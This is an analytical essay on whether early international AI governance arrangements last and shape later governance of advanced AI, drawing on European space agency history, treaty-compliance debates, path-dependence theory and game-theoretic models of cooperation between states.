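# Whether Early International Coordination on AI Lasts and Shapes the Later Governance of Advanced AI

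## What the question asks and what would answer it

Governments have coordinated on artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles. Summits, a treaty, a network of testing institutes and several rounds of company promises followed. All of these are recent, and most are voluntary. Their drafters had the AI systems of the day in mind, and it is an open question whether their work will affect advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems substantially more capable than those.

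The word "arrangement" covers any agreed form of coordination on AI among states, companies or other actors. Six kinds exist:

- Principles and declarations set out what good AI policy looks like, and Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that they now outpace the institutions needed to apply them.
- Summits bring governments and companies together every so often, beginning at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.
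- Technical networks link government institutes that test AI models; ten countries and the European Union agreed on the main one in Seoul in May 2024, as Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next* (2024) recounts.
- Treaties bind the parties that ratify them, and the first on AI, from the Council of Europe, had one of the five ratifications it needs by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).
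- Bilateral talks include the dialogue between the United States and China, which are planning a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports.
- Company pledges are developers' promises about their own conduct, such as the White House accord of September 2026, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

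### Form, function and shaping

Whether such arrangements will "last and matter" involves three questions. The first is whether the form persists, meaning that the same body, forum or text still exists. The second is whether the function persists, meaning that the work continues, possibly under a new name or in a successor body. The third is whether the arrangement shapes what comes later, so that later governance differs from what it would have been without it. Anyone can check the form against a calendar of meetings, but assessing the function takes more judgement. Most of the difficulty lies in the third question, because nobody can observe how governance would have developed without the arrangement.

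Whether an institution lasts is a separate question from whether its work continues or influences governments. A forum can meet every year for decades without changing anything a government does, and a body can close while its staff continue the same work under another name. Some cases are less clear. In December 2025 the network of AI safety institutes took a new name without the word "safety" and described its focus as the science of measurement and evaluation, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network survived, but whether it kept its function depends on how much of its original purpose one thinks the new description covers.

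European space cooperation is a useful case because it is finished and well documented. In the early 1960s six countries founded the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a heavy rocket. The same six and four others founded the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), mainly to run scientific satellites. Both founding conventions took effect in 1964 (ESA 2015). ESRO launched seven science satellites, about half the number it had planned, while ELDO never built a rocket that could consistently put satellites into orbit, according to SpaceNews. In December 1972 ministers decided to merge the two into a single European Space Agency (ESA), and ten states signed its convention on 30 May 1975.

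So the two forms ended, though ESRO's convention outlasted its name. ESRO took the name ESA on 31 May 1975 but kept working under the ESRO convention until October 1980, when France became the last of the ten to ratify the new one. ESA's *Signature of the Convention to entry in force* (2025) describes a clause that would have let the organisation go back to calling itself ESRO if ratification took more than three years. Ratification took more than five, but the organisation kept the name ESA.

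ESRO's activities became the core of the new agency, ESA. In June 1975 ESA wrote to its partners that the change of name did not affect any existing contracts, rights or obligations, in a letter that ESA (2024) reproduces in part. ELDO, by contrast, had already ended its programmes. Article XIX of the convention, which ESA publishes, transfers all the rights and obligations of both bodies to the new agency, but in practice ESA took over only "selected residual activities" from ELDO, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament. The ambition to build a European launcher survived through ESRO, as the same answer lists a satellite launch vehicle among the programmes that came from it.

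Some evidence suggests that the two old bodies shaped ESA. The drafters of ESA's convention worked from the text of ESRO's, and ESRO's director general, Roy Gibson, became ESA's. Past failure also had an influence. The Belgian minister who chaired the preparatory conference said ESA's wider remit came from a resolve to "learn the lessons of the past". Gibson later told SpaceNews that ESA would have been hard to create without ESRO. He was in a position to know, but having run ESRO, he may have overstated its importance. But the ten governments that wanted a space programme in 1962 still wanted one in 1975, so they might have built something much like ESA even without the earlier bodies.

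### The rival explanation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the classic general statement of that last suspicion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were arguing against the "managerial school", scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even where nobody enforces them, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign.

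They illustrate the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses will pick easier pieces, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the music was.

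Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In their worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation, but a cut of more than about 37 percent does not hold even if the retaliation never ends. If states are unwilling to punish one another, we should therefore expect them to sign shallow treaties and keep them, which is roughly what the managerial school had observed.

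Some well-known agreements fit this pattern. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol required came before the treaty was ratified.

Downs and colleagues were writing about compliance, but their argument extends easily to both halves of the present question. Suppose several governments share an interest in keeping dangerous AI models out of criminal hands. They sign a vague statement early on, when they can agree on nothing more specific. Ten years later, when the danger is clearer, they sign a strict treaty. An observer might conclude that the statement led to the treaty. On the selection account, the shared interest produced both, and the governments would have signed the treaty at the same time without the statement. An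 arrangement's survival is equally weak evidence of its influence, since it may last for decades precisely because it requires nothing of its members.

This does not hold in every case, and Downs and colleagues do not claim that it does. They grant that the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made real cuts and had no enforcement provisions. They then question how deep those treaties were, since the Soviet system that serves as the baseline no longer exists. That objection is fair but a little too convenient, because if the baseline can move whenever a treaty looks successful, hardly any treaty could count against the theory.

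A later dispute tested this statistically, using Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which states undertake not to restrict currency payments. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that states that accepted this obligation tended to honour it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the commitment made states comply (constraint) or whether the states that signed were already inclined to do so (screening). Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. Later modelling of the same case, with looser statistical assumptions, found both effects. Since both may also operate in AI governance, the useful question is how much of the later pattern remains after accounting for what governments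 wanted anyway.

### What evidence would separate the two accounts

Reused texts, definitions, staff and procedures are worth tracking because they can help show whether an early agreement shaped a later one. Shared interests can explain why states reach a second agreement that resembles the first, but they explain much less well why it uses the same words. Suppose the United States and China set a threshold for notifying each other of AI incidents, and a treaty among forty states later adopts the same threshold, although several other thresholds would have worked. The states' interest in having a threshold would not explain why they chose that one.

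Such borrowing is to be expected partly because it can save time. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how to design institutions for governing AI, observes that governments facing unexpected change have historically drawn on existing institutions and texts because that can be quicker than developing new ones. But this also weakens the test, because drafters who copy to save time may copy only the parts that nobody cares about. Continuity of staff is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. ESRO's legal adviser, Michel Bourély, helped to draft the ESA convention and then became ESA's legal adviser. He could have carried old habits into the new agency, but his appointment may show only that Europe had few space lawyers.

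A borrowed rule is stronger evidence of lasting influence when it constrains someone. In a small example from 1975 to 1980, the governing council of the European Space Agency (ESA) applied the agency's new convention wherever it did not conflict with that of the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), and had to proceed by consensus. When consensus failed, the council had to fall back on the ESRO convention, including its limitations. The old text still restricted governments that had already signed a replacement they preferred, which is hard to explain by what they wanted at the time.

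The other kind of evidence is cooperation that survives a change in members' interests. On the selection account, cooperation should weaken once an important member stands to gain by leaving. Downs and colleagues thought this was happening to the nuclear non-proliferation regime because the weapons had become relatively cheaper. If an arrangement survives such a change and still demands something of its members, the arrangement itself is probably helping to sustain cooperation. Survival alone is not enough, because a forum can outlast a hostile government by dropping any demands that government would resist.

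Nobody observes a government's interests directly. Inferring them from its behaviour, by assuming that a government that stayed must have wanted to stay, makes the selection account impossible to disprove. Evidence that a government's interests have changed must therefore come from elsewhere, such as an election, a declared change of policy or a reduction in the disadvantages of acting alone.

Two simpler checks are of limited use. A change in behaviour before the agreement, as with the ozone treaty, favours selection, but a change afterwards may still have been caused by something else that happened in between. Comparing members with non-members is also unreliable, because members chose to join, which exaggerates the treaty's effect, and outsiders sometimes adopt its norms without signing, which hides the effect.

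The question is also harder to answer for AI because most of the later governance does not exist yet. Researchers can check whether AI documents reuse wording from two or three years earlier, and they can study other fields where the later governance already exists, but neither can replace decades of evidence about AI itself.

### Why the answer matters now

The two accounts imply different uses of a negotiator's time. If selection explains nearly everything, the exact wording of a declaration in 2026 matters little, and negotiators should work on whatever changes governments' interests or deters cheating. If early arrangements do shape later ones, negotiators should push hard on the definitions, the membership list and the choice of host organisation, even in a non-binding document.

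The second possibility rests on path dependence, in which early steps make some later options easier or more likely and others harder. The strong form is lock-in, which *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes as a past choice that puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. Stix applies the idea to AI institutions, which are hard to change once established and can "constrain or catalyse" later governance.

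That process does not favour good arrangements over bad ones. The Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, won consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and Downs and colleagues report that pollution then increased. An AI agreement could be weakened in the same way, and its existence could become a reason not to negotiate a better one. An agreement may also have the wrong members. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, points out that only one African country belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and warns of "governance dependency" on rules that others wrote. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* raises the same worry about India, as standards emerge from American-led, Chinese-led and United Nations forums at once.

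Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states might set and enforce deeper rules than a large one, though they say they do not know whether states really have to choose between wide membership and deep rules. According to Report, about 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Governments that take up the proposal will have to decide whether to found the body on the limited agreement available today or wait for a stronger one. Waiting could also limit later choices, since Stix expects a decision against building an institution to have lock-in effects of its own.

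## Theories of why international arrangements last and shape their successors

Lock-in is one of several reasons scholars give why an international arrangement might outlast the conditions that produced it. Five schools of thought offer explanations, and an example shows where they disagree. Suppose that in 2030 the United States loses interest in the network of government institutes that test AI models. It formally remains a member but stops sending senior officials and paying for joint work.

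### Five explanations of survival

Realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states, would expect the network to fade. They argue that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and abandon them when those interests change. Some realists allow for a delay, because decisions take time and effort and governments do not reassess every membership every year. The network might then look robust because it kept meeting for several years after its main backer had given up on it.

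Robert Keohane gave the best-known argument against this view in 1984. He accepted that states create institutions out of self-interest, but argued that maintaining an institution is easier than creating one. Founding a body takes long negotiations, which states would rather not repeat. Members will therefore keep even a mediocre institution as long as the information they get from it is worth more than its upkeep. They will also tend to hand it new problems, since adding an item to an existing agenda is easier than founding another body. By Keohane's reasoning, the other members would keep the network going if their shared test results were worth the expense. That condition might not be met, because many of the models worth testing come from American companies.

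Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that leaving an institution tends to get harder the longer people use it, because they acquire skills and relationships that fit it. On this view, the network's survival would depend on how much members other than the United States had built around it by 2030. If regulators in ten countries had written its tests into their own procedures, those tests would be hard to drop whether or not the United States took part.

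Constructivists, who study how norms and identities shape what states want, would focus more on the habit of testing than on the network. Officials who have tested models before release for years may come to see testing as what a responsible government does, and keep doing it without calculating the benefit. Constructivists accept that norms can be challenged, but they expect change to be slow because it requires people to question a routine.

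Organisation theorists treat an institution's staff as actors with their own aims. When a secretariat has finished its task or lost its sponsor, its staff look for new tasks to justify its budget. This explanation applies only to arrangements that have a secretariat. The OECD has a large one, but almost nobody's job depends on a summit series that moves from one host government to the next.

The schools also disagree about whether and how early arrangements shape later ones. Realists expect later governance to reflect power at the time, whatever came before. Keohane's and Pierson's arguments both suggest that early arrangements have influence mainly if their institutions survive, because using an existing institution takes less effort than building a new one. Constructivists think an arrangement can still matter after it ends, since a norm can outlive the body that spread it.

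The arguments for survival apply most strongly to formal organisations, which take a lot of resources to found and have permanent staff. Most AI arrangements are voluntary and need fairly few resources, so these theories give the least reason to expect survival for the kind of arrangement most common in AI. Even formal organisations have failed to survive more often than the theories suggest.

### Increasing returns

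Many writers use "path dependence" to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson means something narrower: each step in one direction makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of carrying on grow relative to those of switching. Economists call this increasing returns. Brian Arthur had identified four conditions that produce it in technologies, and the economic historian Douglass North had argued that institutions meet them too. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI governance:

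- High set-up costs reward people for sticking with what they have. A government that has hired scarce specialists and negotiated access to companies' models gets more from using that institute again than from starting another.
- Learning makes a familiar system work better. Evaluators get faster at running joint tests, and negotiators find out which phrases each capital will accept.
- Coordination effects arise when something becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A company would rather take one safety test that thirty governments recognise than take thirty different ones.
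- Expectations can fulfil themselves. If governments believe that one forum will become the main one, they send their ministers there, and it does.

Pierson thinks these effects are stronger in politics than in markets. A badly run firm loses customers to its competitors, but public institutions seldom have a competitor that could replace them. Political results are also hard to measure, so people can misjudge an institution for years. And politicians have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the American pension system's long-term shortfall because it was "some other guy's problem". Governments have the same reason to put off reforming a weak AI agreement, since the one that reopens the negotiation bears the burden and a later one gets most of the benefit.

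The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare. If one option is clearly better in the long run, investors can profit by backing it early. If nobody could have known it was better, Liebowitz and Margolis saw little point in calling the outcome inefficient. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital to build one, so its builders cannot collect the long-term gains. His reply also applies well to AI treaties, because their benefits would go to every country, whether or not it had helped to negotiate them.

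Much of Pierson's evidence for persistence comes from domestic politics. He cites Theda Skocpol's count of 58 American voluntary associations that had once enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (0.5 percent for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold when Skocpol counted. But the count includes only groups that grew very large, so it does not measure how many disappear early on, and most AI arrangements are still at that early stage.

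The argument is also less certain to hold in international politics than in domestic politics. A government can ultimately force people to obey laws they dislike, but a state can leave most international arrangements and can simply stop attending a voluntary one. Pierson grants that models of competition may be useful for understanding international relations. Some international rules are hard to change, such as European Union rules that require unanimity, but a voluntary pledge has no amendment procedure to protect it. In AI governance, coordination effects probably matter most of the four, because they give a government a reason to stay even when it is free to leave.

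### The urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw. If that ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. After n draws, of which k were red, the chance of red on the next draw is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

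The first three draws are all red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. After that, the long-run share of red will be 4/5 on average, but black still ends up with the majority in one run out of 16. At the start, the long-run share is unpredictable because every value between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. Within any single run, however, the share settles down as the urn fills. The first draw moves the share of the drawn colour from 50 to 67 percent, while a draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by less than one percentage point.

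Pierson concludes that the order of events is crucial in such processes. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, showed that the urn does not fully support this conclusion. Drawing three reds and then a black has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. Drawing a black and then three reds has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20, and both sequences leave the same balls in the urn. An early draw matters because it affects the odds of so many later ones, but the odds of the next draw depend only on which balls are in the urn, not on the order in which they were added. Order often matters more for international rules. If companies settle on a technical standard before governments negotiate a treaty, the treaty may well differ from one negotiated first.

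Page also varied the rule for adding balls. In one version each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so a colour that gets ahead falls back, and the urn tends towards half and half whatever its starting mix. Rivalry between great powers could work like this if China answers every American-led forum with one of its own, since neither side's early lead would then grow. In another version both colours have increasing returns, but one gains far more from each draw and always dominates in the end. Chance in the early draws then affects only how long that takes. This is close to the selection account of Downs and colleagues.

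The original urn model fits the spread of definitions and test methods fairly well. Each government that adopts a definition makes it more attractive to the next, several options would have worked, and the early choice may owe a lot to chance, such as who was hosting the meeting. The model fits larger questions badly, because governments look ahead instead of drawing at random, and an American or Chinese decision counts for more than one ball. Governments also withdraw and forums close, but the urn never loses a ball. Finally, the urn only ever contains the same two colours, while advanced AI may need kinds of rules that nobody has yet proposed.

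Page points to a theorem that a process's early history has no effect on its long-run pattern if the process has a limited number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. Anyone who thinks the AI arrangements of the 2020s will matter for decades should therefore be able to say what preserves their effect, such as an option they permanently closed off.

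### How old rules shape new ones

Institutions can also change a great deal without anyone deciding to replace them. In one such process, which political scientists call layering, governments add new rules without removing the old ones. The European Space Agency's two overlapping conventions are an example. An AI treaty might likewise build on a voluntary pledge by adding a duty to report incidents while keeping the pledge's definition of an incident.

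In drift, the rules stay the same while the world around them changes. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example, though to make a different point. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. As industry used more of them, a rule that protected the ozone layer increasingly harmed the climate, and states took almost three decades to agree on a correction. AI rules could drift faster. A rule that covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will miss more and more dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing power.

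Conversion means using an existing institution for a new purpose. The IMF was set up to oversee fixed exchange rates and, after those collapsed in the early 1970s, became best known for lending to countries in financial crisis. The network of AI safety institutes may be undergoing a similar shift, if its change of name leads to different work. In both drift and conversion the institution keeps its form, so a list of active institutions would show no change.

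Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), explain which responses to a new problem states try first. They assume that governments have limited time and foresight, and so accept the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. States first take a new problem to the institution that obviously deals with it, as they would take a new virus to the World Health Organization. If several institutions could handle it, states select among them. If none fits, they change one, for example by revising its treaty. They create a new institution only when these options fail, most often after a breakdown or a major crisis, as they did after the Second World War.

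If this is right, an early AI body gains much of its influence from already existing when the next problem arrives. It only has to be tolerable to have this influence, and it can then keep a better body from being created. The book's opening case shows how long a working institution can last. The Mixed Courts of Egypt opened in 1876 to settle international commercial disputes, decided nearly 24,000 cases a year by the mid-1920s, and survived a British occupation and a world war before closing in 1949. They are largely forgotten today. They may have influenced later courts, but their longevity and heavy caseload did not make them an obvious model.

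The book's cases also suggest that uncertainty about who will gain may make early agreements easy to reach but unstable. In the final chapter, *Conclusion*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) report that negotiators agreed fairly quickly when they did not know how unequally an agreement would later distribute gains, but a contentious revision always followed. Governments today can only guess whose companies a common safety test would hold back, so they might accept one now and fight over it once they know. The cases come from trade and commerce, though, and governments may take more care over an agreement that affects their security.

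### Critical junctures

Scholars call a period of rapid institutional change a critical juncture. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, finds that all definitions of the term involve events, usually concentrated in a short time, that have a crucial effect on much later outcomes. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it more strictly as a relatively short period in which the usual economic, ideological and organisational constraints on politics loosen, so that powerful people have more options than normal and their choices have potentially larger consequences. They complain that many scholars use the term casually, as a convenient starting point for a story about what came next.

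To show that a period was a critical juncture, Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to trace the decisions closely and ask what else the people involved could plausibly have done. The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, may not meet this standard. The rivalry between the United States and China had not eased, and the governments present probably could not have founded a binding regulator, even though the lack of institutions for governing AI made many outcomes seem possible. They could choose whom to invite, what to call the subject and whether to meet again.

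Those smaller choices could still have lasting effects. Pierson stresses that under path dependence, even a minor event can have large consequences if it comes at the right time. A crisis might loosen the bigger constraints, though scholars disagree about whether governments should wait for one.

### Designing the first AI institutions

Stix applied this literature to the AI institutions that governments were about to build in 2021. Her claim that such bodies constrain or catalyse later governance rests on the difficulty of forecasting AI progress. Experts disagree widely about it, so founders have to settle an institution's structure before they know what systems it will have to govern, and governments then deal with those systems through whatever body they have.

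Stix divides that structure into purpose (what the institution does), geography (which countries it covers) and capacity (what staff and infrastructure it has). A body that only coordinates its members' work can still have a strong effect on what follows, because it will amplify what its members already agree on, and projects outside that common position will lose support. Members with more resources are better able to set the common position. Choices about geography can matter just as much, as when the European Union limited one of its early AI initiatives to "like-minded" countries.

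This is a careful extension of general theory, but the evidence that institutions resist change comes from older bodies in other fields. Stix also argues that building a new institution may be quicker and cheaper than restructuring an old one. That is hard to reconcile with Jupille and colleagues, who expect creating a new institution to be the last resort. It also weakens the case for lock-in, because governments that can easily set up an alternative to a bad institution are not stuck with it.

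Cihon and colleagues asked whether a single body should govern a coherent set of AI issues or many bodies should share the work. A central body would have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. One body would also save small countries and civil society groups from attending meetings all over the world.

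However, central bodies are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. A central body would also make it harder to combine wide membership with deep rules, a trade-off that Downs and colleagues raised.

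Cihon and colleagues worry most about a poorly designed central body, which they consider worse than having many bodies. If it failed publicly, it could discredit later and better proposals. If it survived without achieving much, it could obstruct them. Either way, it would make later governance worse. They do not think central bodies have to be brittle, and they suggest periodic renegotiation, modular expansion and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless members renew them. These measures would make an institution more adaptable by weakening its lock-in, so a founder who wants both flexibility and lasting influence has to give up some of one to get the other.

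### Whether fast technical change breaks the path

The speed of AI development is a reason to doubt that early choices will keep their influence, because increasing returns depend on investments that keep their value. An institute that has spent two years learning to evaluate chatbots may find that little of its skill applies to large teams of AI agents. Set-up costs don't protect an existing institution if members have to rebuild it for each generation of systems, and a shared test stops being useful once every new model passes it.

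Cihon and colleagues raise a similar objection when they warn that technology may outpace a central institution. They worry that the institution will fail to adapt, but this doesn't mean its early influence will fade, because an outdated institution may still be very effective at blocking alternatives.

A better reply to the objection is that definitions and procedures can outlast the technology they first dealt with. Cihon and colleagues trace one method, setting numerical targets with deadlines, through four environmental agreements as the pollutants and industries changed. The Montreal Protocol took the method from an earlier convention on air pollution that crosses borders, and the Kyoto Protocol took it from Montreal. Most countries still frame their pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement in the same way.

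The example is good, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Negotiators might have settled on a number and a date without a precedent, because that is a natural way to write a promise to cut almost anything. The obligation also weakened even as the format survived. The Paris Agreement has few binding duties because its negotiators wanted the United States to be able to join without a Senate vote. American politics mattered more than treaty history in deciding how much to demand. These agreements also followed one another over decades, whereas AI systems can change substantially between two annual meetings.

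The reply is therefore strongest for the parts of an arrangement that do not refer to particular AI abilities, such as who must report an incident, to whom and how soon. Lists of dangerous capabilities and the contents of tests will probably need replacing every few years. The procedure for replacing them may still last, and whoever controls it will have some influence over each new version.

### Many overlapping bodies

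In the spring of 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United Nations Secretary-General supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping bodies with different members, none of which has authority over the rest. One already exists for climate change and includes a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and a coalition of cities.

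Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because its governance has at least four tasks: understanding the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. Some of these need nearly every country to take part, while others may be possible only among a few countries that trust one another. Separate bodies can also begin with non-binding texts instead of waiting for a treaty. The scientists' call in October 2026 for an international body on containment standards shows that the idea of one strong institution persists, but any such body would now join many existing ones.

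In a regime complex, where several institutions cover the same issue, each institution has less influence. A government that dislikes one forum can use another or create its own, and Klein and Patrick expect this especially between rivals such as the United States and China. Powerful states are best able to do this. According to Cihon and colleagues, rich countries moved intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. A neglected forum may stay open because keeping it running costs its members little, so an institution's survival is even weaker evidence of its influence in a regime complex.

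A set of linked institutions may be harder to change than any one of them. Pierson, following North, argues that path dependence is often strongest among institutions that have grown to fit one another. If a treaty, a technical standard and several national laws all use the same definition of a serious AI incident, any one government could leave the treaty, but changing the definition would mean persuading all the bodies that use it. Overlapping arrangements can also merge, as various trade agreements did in the WTO, though that took decades.

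Having many bodies also makes it harder to trace how one shapes another, because the same phrase may appear in five documents within a year. Cihon and colleagues proposed tracking how AI bodies relate to one another by mapping their citations and comparing their texts by computer. This could help show which bodies copied which, but not whether the most copied body had the best ideas or just the most powerful members.

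## Formal models of when agreements hold

Keohane argues that states keep institutions out of self-interest, but his argument does not specify how strong that interest has to be. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to make the question precise enough for calculation.

### The threat of retaliation

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states choose each year whether to hold back their most dangerous AI research or to race ahead. If both hold back, each gets a reward (R) of 3 points. If both race, each gets 1 point (P). If one races while the other holds back, the racing state gets 5 points (T, for temptation) and the other gets nothing. Racing earns a state more points whatever the other does, so in a single year both race and get 1 point each, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back.

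Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats today may lose cooperation later. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point received next year. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Keeping the deal is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T this year and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). The deal holds if keeping it is worth at least as much as cheating, which simplifies to:

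δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The two states can cooperate as long as a point next year is worth at least half a point now.

The "year" here stands for the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) makes this explicit by deriving a similar condition that depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection time. A government that is twice as impatient can therefore still keep the same deal if the other side catches cheating twice as fast. Between equally powerful states, even splits are also easier to sustain than lopsided ones, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

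AI might end the game by giving one side a decisive lead, after which the other can no longer retaliate. Suppose this happens with probability p each year. Next year's cooperation then happens only with probability 1 − p, so δ(1 − p) replaces δ in the condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal holds only if 0.9 × (1 − p) ≥ 0.5, so it fails once p exceeds about 44 percent. Cooperation can therefore hold even when the two states expect the game to last only a little more than two years.

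This result assumes that a state's payoff after the game ends does not depend on how it behaved earlier, so the final payoff is the same for cheats and honest states and drops out of the comparison. But a state that has been racing is presumably more likely to gain the lead. Suppose that a state racing alone when the lead arrives gets a prize of W extra points, and that neither state has this advantage if both are racing. The expected gain from cheating this year then rises from T − R to T − R + pW. With a prize of 10 points, the deal fails once p exceeds about 24 percent, and with a prize of 100 points the limit is about 8 percent. For comparison, permanent cooperation with no risk of an ending is worth 30 points. The danger to the agreement therefore comes mostly from the prize, much less from the chance that the game will end.

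### Harder bargaining over longer deals

The states in this game have only one possible deal, whereas real negotiators have many and disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore adds a bargaining phase in which two states prefer different deals and each holds out, hoping the other will concede. Both go without the benefits of cooperation while they wait. Once one concedes, they enforce the chosen deal by threatening permanent retaliation.

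Patience makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes the states bargain harder, because better terms are worth more the longer they apply. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the discount rate, which is low for patient states. In Fearon's example, the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent, so the average delay is one year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, it would be five years. The delay also grows if the states' patience stays the same but they expect the benefits of cooperation to last longer. The expectation that an AI treaty will govern relations for decades could thus prevent governments from agreeing on it.

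The opposite case may describe much of AI diplomacy so far. States that expect to be unable to enforce any deal have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon suggests that they may then sign vague agreements for other political purposes. Quick agreement on a set of AI principles might therefore mean that nobody expected the principles to be binding. It might also mean only that governments wanted similar texts, since the delay shrinks as x − y does.

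Fearon finds some support in trade rounds that stalled over who would make concessions, and in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the United States should not give up bargaining power for little in return when the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely. But this test is preliminary, as Fearon acknowledges, because a government's patience is hard to measure.

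The result also assumes that only two deals are possible. If the states can propose any compromise and know each other's interests, models usually predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's interests, models can predict either a quick settlement or a long delay. States in larger groups have a further reason to settle, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. That pressure would have little effect on the United States or China in talks on advanced AI, because an agreement that excluded either one would leave out a leading developer.

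### When power shifts

Retaliation can enforce an agreement only if the injured state is still able to retaliate. A state that expects to become much stronger may sincerely promise to share its gains, but its rival will be unable to enforce that promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because both sides would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it when circumstances change.

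*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes three kinds of commitment problem. A state may attack a rising rival before it becomes too strong, or strike first because surprise gives it an advantage. Two states may also fail to agree over something that itself confers power, such as strategic territory. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism can cause all three. Bargaining breaks down when the rate at which power shifts exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two states could secure by force.

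Suppose two states, A and B, share territory worth 1 point a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that value, and each side now has an even chance of winning the whole territory. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points a year to B. Next year, A's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent and stay there. A could then get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points a year by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves B with 0.36. If B's discount factor is above about 0.94, B does better to attack now, even if A offers it the whole territory for this year. If A's chance rose only to 70 percent, B would keep 0.44 points a year and would prefer peace.

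Patience has the opposite effect here to its effect in the retaliation game. A patient state cares more about the years when it will be weak, so it has more reason to act while it is strong.

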